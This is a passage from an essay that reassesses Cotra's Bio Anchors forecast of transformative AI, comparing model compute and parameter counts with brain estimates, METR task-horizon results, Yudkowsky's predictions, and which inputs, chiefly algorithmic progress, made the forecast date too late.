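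Cotra's report also limits total progress, allowing the short-horizon anchor at most a hundredfold gain this century. Grok 4 would therefore count as at most 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a comparison with that anchor. Anyone who uses the faster rates has to discard this limit too.

### Size and running cost

The comparison with brains is easier for a model whose size we know. Mistral AI's Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model that has about 1.05 trillion parameters and uses about 49 billion of them for each token. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is 3 × 10^14 parameters, nearly 300 times Mistral Large 4's total.

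Cotra explains that in a simple network, each parameter in use accounts for roughly one multiplication and one addition. Mistral Large 4 therefore performs about 2 × 49 billion, or 10^11, FLOP per token. (This excludes the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.) A person reads about five tokens a second, so the model performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. That is 20,000 times less than Cotra's transformative model, 2,000 times less than her central estimate for the brain, and 20 times less than the bottom of the range that Carlsmith finds plausible for the brain.

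A server can run Mistral Large 4 faster than anyone reads. At 100 tokens a second, the model performs 10^13 FLOP/s, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. It would have to process 10,000 tokens a second, enough to get through a long novel in under a minute, to use as much computation as a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s. In an eight-hour working day, such a brain performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP. The model could process some 300 million tokens with the same amount, so even very long reasoning on a single problem uses little computation compared with a brain's working day.

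The ratio of computation to parameters has fallen, which Cotra did not expect. Her figure was about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, and for Mistral Large 4 the ratio is about 0.5. Mixture-of-experts models have many more parameters but leave most of them idle at any moment. For these models, her data formula doesn't specify whether P should be all the parameters or only the active ones. With her exponent of 0.8, the choice changes the data requirement about twelvefold.

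Cotra also estimates a mouse's brain at about 10^12 synapses and 10^12 FLOP/s, which makes Mistral Large 4 about the same size by those measures. She ranked the models of 2020 between bees and mice, and the same reasoning would make this one roughly as capable as a mouse. That is implausible, since models of this kind now write working software. At least for language tasks, a machine seems to need much less computation than the size of animals' brains would suggest.

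It doesn't follow that AGI could run on 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, because Mistral Large 4 is not AGI, and the leading developers rarely reveal how large their strongest models are. The brain also uses much of its computation to see, move and keep a body alive, and nobody knows how much it uses for language. The figures don't show that Carlsmith's estimate was too high either, since he was estimating how much computation is enough to match everything a brain can do.

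According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a given level of performance has also fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. The decline reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods, but it suggests that any comparison between a brain and a particular model will soon be out of date.

### What the strongest models can do

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their abilities by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that in early 2026 models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through those that take hours, and had almost reached those that take a day. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early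 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so they can't show how well the best models would do on a month's work.

A model that succeeds half the time on two-day tasks is very useful to a programmer who can check the results, but much less useful where errors are serious or hard to notice. METR's tasks are also more self-contained than most jobs, in which people have to work out what needs doing and learn unfamiliar things as they go.

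Cotra had in mind a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%. She thought a single model could cause this either by taking over a large share of jobs or by speeding up research on some other transformative technology by much more than tenfold. Nothing like this acceleration had happened to the world economy by October 2026.

No model has yet transformed the economy, which is some evidence that a transformative model requires more compute than developers have used. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a developer may have used 5 × 10^26 FLOP on a training plan that was far from the best, and a transformative model would take time to affect the economy after training. Still, developers have now done many large training runs with a variety of methods, and if 10^25 FLOP had been enough, one of them would probably have found out.

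How much this evidence rules out depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If progress was sixfold a year, and setting aside doubts about the conversion, Grok 4 was equivalent to 4 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms. Since it was not transformative, the 2020 requirement was probably higher than that, which removes most of the lifetime anchor's probability and nearly half of the short-horizon anchor's. If progress was slow, Grok 4 was equivalent to only 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the fact that it did not transform the economy rules out very little. Fast progress therefore implies that the requirement has fallen further since 2020, but also that it probably started higher than Cotra's distribution suggests.

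Good test results show only how much computation was enough for the tested tasks, with the methods that developers happened to use, so they don't confirm a low requirement either. A model that mastered every task METR can devise might still lack something it needs to be transformative, or it might need only slightly more reliability, and we couldn't tell which from its scores.

### Yudkowsky's predictions

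In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky doubted that mixture of experts would become the next trend. Later models showed that he was wrong, but his argument didn't depend on this doubt, because he thought something else would become the next trend if mixture of experts didn't.

He has a good case by his own lower standard, which was a change within deep learning that reduced the computing needed faster than by half every two years. Measured progress in predicting text has been about three times as fast as that, although the gains came from many improvements and nobody has shown how much mixture of experts contributed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges him instead by whether a new paradigm has arrived, and by that standard he hasn't been right yet. His essay supports both readings.

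Nobody has directly tested Yudkowsky's suspicion that the exact GPT recipe would mostly level off near GPT-4. A test would take a network of 3 × 10^14 parameters, and developers have since changed both the design and the training. The results so far count against his suspicion. Grok 4 took 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, and the measured relationships between compute and performance have mostly held. Yudkowsky had underestimated scaling before. He admits in the essay that he had argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how well AI designs would scale without separate work on every field, and that the success of AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 surprised him more than his stated position should have allowed.

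The size of recent models gives him some support, however. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP or so to train, about two and a half times as much as GPT-4. GPT-4 had taken nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3. So much of the improvement after GPT-4 must have come from something other than larger training runs.

Part of it came from new ways of using computation, and his expectation of a different approach held up best here. Since about 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and gets a reward for success, to teach models to reason at length. They then let the finished models use far more computation on each answer. Some critics of the retrospective think this is exactly the kind of change he meant. They think it changed how capable a model becomes with a given amount of training compute, which the report's whole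 calculation depends on.

People who defend the report say the change is limited. They argue that longer reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't extend it by the many orders of magnitude that separate GPT-3 from Grok 4. They also argue that reinforcement learning is far less efficient than ordinary training on text, and that the skills it produces are uneven. Some of its early gains may have been easy because developers had spent so little on it before. If they are right, developers can't repeat the large improvement from reinforcement learning many times.

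Cotra had also anticipated some of it. Her suggestion of chaining short reasoning steps had a second stage, in which the model learns to produce the conclusion directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned similarly, by searching through many moves and then imitating the results of the search. She counted such methods as ways to reach a lower anchor, so their success doesn't make her framework useless. But she expected them to take a lot of preparation, and thought horizons of a few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate model would have made short horizons more likely over time. Hers didn't, so it left out the kind of progress that has since helped most with long tasks.

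### The report's predictions

Six years of larger training runs have mostly supported the report's bet on scaling. Cotra was also right about what short-horizon training could do, at least for code. In July 2020 the available coding tools used small models, such as the 0.37-billion-parameter model in Microsoft's IntelliCode Compose, and she thought they were "a little bit useful" for routine programming. She proposed improving them with reinforcement learning that rewarded a model when its code ran without errors, passed tests or pleased a human reviewer, and developers have since done much the same. She thought such training might also automate customer service, scheduling, and looking up and summarising research papers, and people now use language models for all of these. It is harder to establish whether these uses amount to the 5% of paid work she had in mind.

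The effective horizon length remains unsettled. Scott Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, treats METR's results as a test of it. Alexander reasons that models already do tasks lasting seconds without being AGI, which rules out the short-horizon anchor, and that few human projects need one person for years. He cites a guess by forecasters on the AI Futures team that AI will need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously speed up its own development. If so, he concludes, all three of Cotra's horizon anchors were off by at least a factor of ten.

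This confuses how long a task takes a person, which METR measures, with how long a model waits for useful feedback during training, which is Cotra's effective horizon. A model could learn almost entirely from feedback on single words and short problems and still complete a task that takes a person a week. Also, under the short-horizon anchor, a training run of about 10^31 FLOP would probably be enough with the methods of 2020, and nobody has done one that large. The failures of models trained with 20,000 times less compute don't refute that prediction, unless one accepts the fastest rate of algorithmic progress.

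If anything, METR's results favour short horizons. Developers still train their models first to predict the next token, which gives immediate feedback, and the problems used for reinforcement learning are mostly much shorter than a person's working life. Models trained this way have progressed from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a day or more. But developers don't publish how much of their compute they use on long problems, and the last steps towards a transformative model could need training in which feedback takes a long time to arrive.

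Even on Alexander's reading, Cotra's ranges are not as far off as he suggests. Her medium range extends to about 12 days and her long range continues to 32 years, so a few weeks or months lies inside the long range. Only the medians, at about nine hours and one year, don't match a few weeks or months.

The report's clearest failure is its rate of algorithmic progress, which Alexander blames for most of the error in its date.

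### Which inputs went wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander explains why Cotra's date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late. He relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model against figures from Epoch AI. Davidson's version added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Cotra's assumptions imply that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but by the figures Crox used it grew 10.7-fold a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200.

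Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. They improved threefold a year, while Cotra had assumed 1.3-fold. The rest came from physical compute, which grew 3.6-fold a year, while her other assumptions imply about 2.8-fold. Alexander considers her forecasts of spending and hardware prices impressively close, but she had left out the possibility that developers would train each model for longer. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. On a logarithmic scale, a third of 3.6-fold growth is about 1.5-fold a year, more than enough to explain the gap in physical compute.

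The share of the error that comes from physical compute depends on the growth rate used. Epoch AI also gives a rate of about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, with a range from four to six. At that rate, physical compute accounts for about two fifths of the error instead of a quarter. In either case, the error in physical compute affects only when developers reach a given requirement, such as 10^34 FLOP. Among these inputs, only a correction to algorithmic progress changes the amount of computation that AGI needs.

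Alexander thinks the anchors mattered little, because the high and low ones cancel out and removing all but the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes the result. He adds that the differences between horizons are small compared with exponential progress. That may be a fair point about dates, since the short and long anchors differ by a factor of ten million, which takes about 13 years to cover at the growth Cotra expected and 7 at the growth Crox reports. But it is a poor argument about how much computing AGI requires, because growth doesn't narrow the gap between the estimates.

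One critic also objected to relying on errors that cancel. The critic imagined an economist's forecast that gave a tenth of its probability to one absurd event and a tenth to another that happened to balance it. The critic argued that the sensible average should reassure nobody, and that people should ask what reasoning produced the absurd cases and whether it also produced the rest. This is unfair to the evolution anchor, which Cotra meant partly as a ceiling, but the critic is right that errors cancelling in the median give no reason to trust the middle anchor.

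A different objection is that correcting one input may not reveal what went wrong. If Cotra had assumed faster progress at the start, she might have adjusted some other uncertain input until the date seemed reasonable again, without intending to mislead anyone. The objector cites her 2022 revision, which moved her median to about 2040. She attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation, and less to events. By the objector's account, she listed about five adjustments and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so the same framework could produce an earlier date in other ways.

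In Cotra's defense, she had very little evidence on algorithmic progress to choose from, and even the unadjusted rate for image classifiers would have been much too slow. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time how little research she had done on this input. His main complaint was that the model mostly restated an assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper, but he also warned readers to be wary of the algorithmic forecast. Alexander thinks the main complaint was mistaken but credits him with seeing that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two weak numbers.

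Alexander's most hopeful claim is that the model works once someone corrects its rates. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the model gave a date of 2030, which matches what many people in the field now expect. But those expectations are also forecasts, and some people formed theirs partly by using models like this one. The corrected model still contains Cotra's starting distribution for the compute that AGI requires, which nobody can check against a result until AGI is built.
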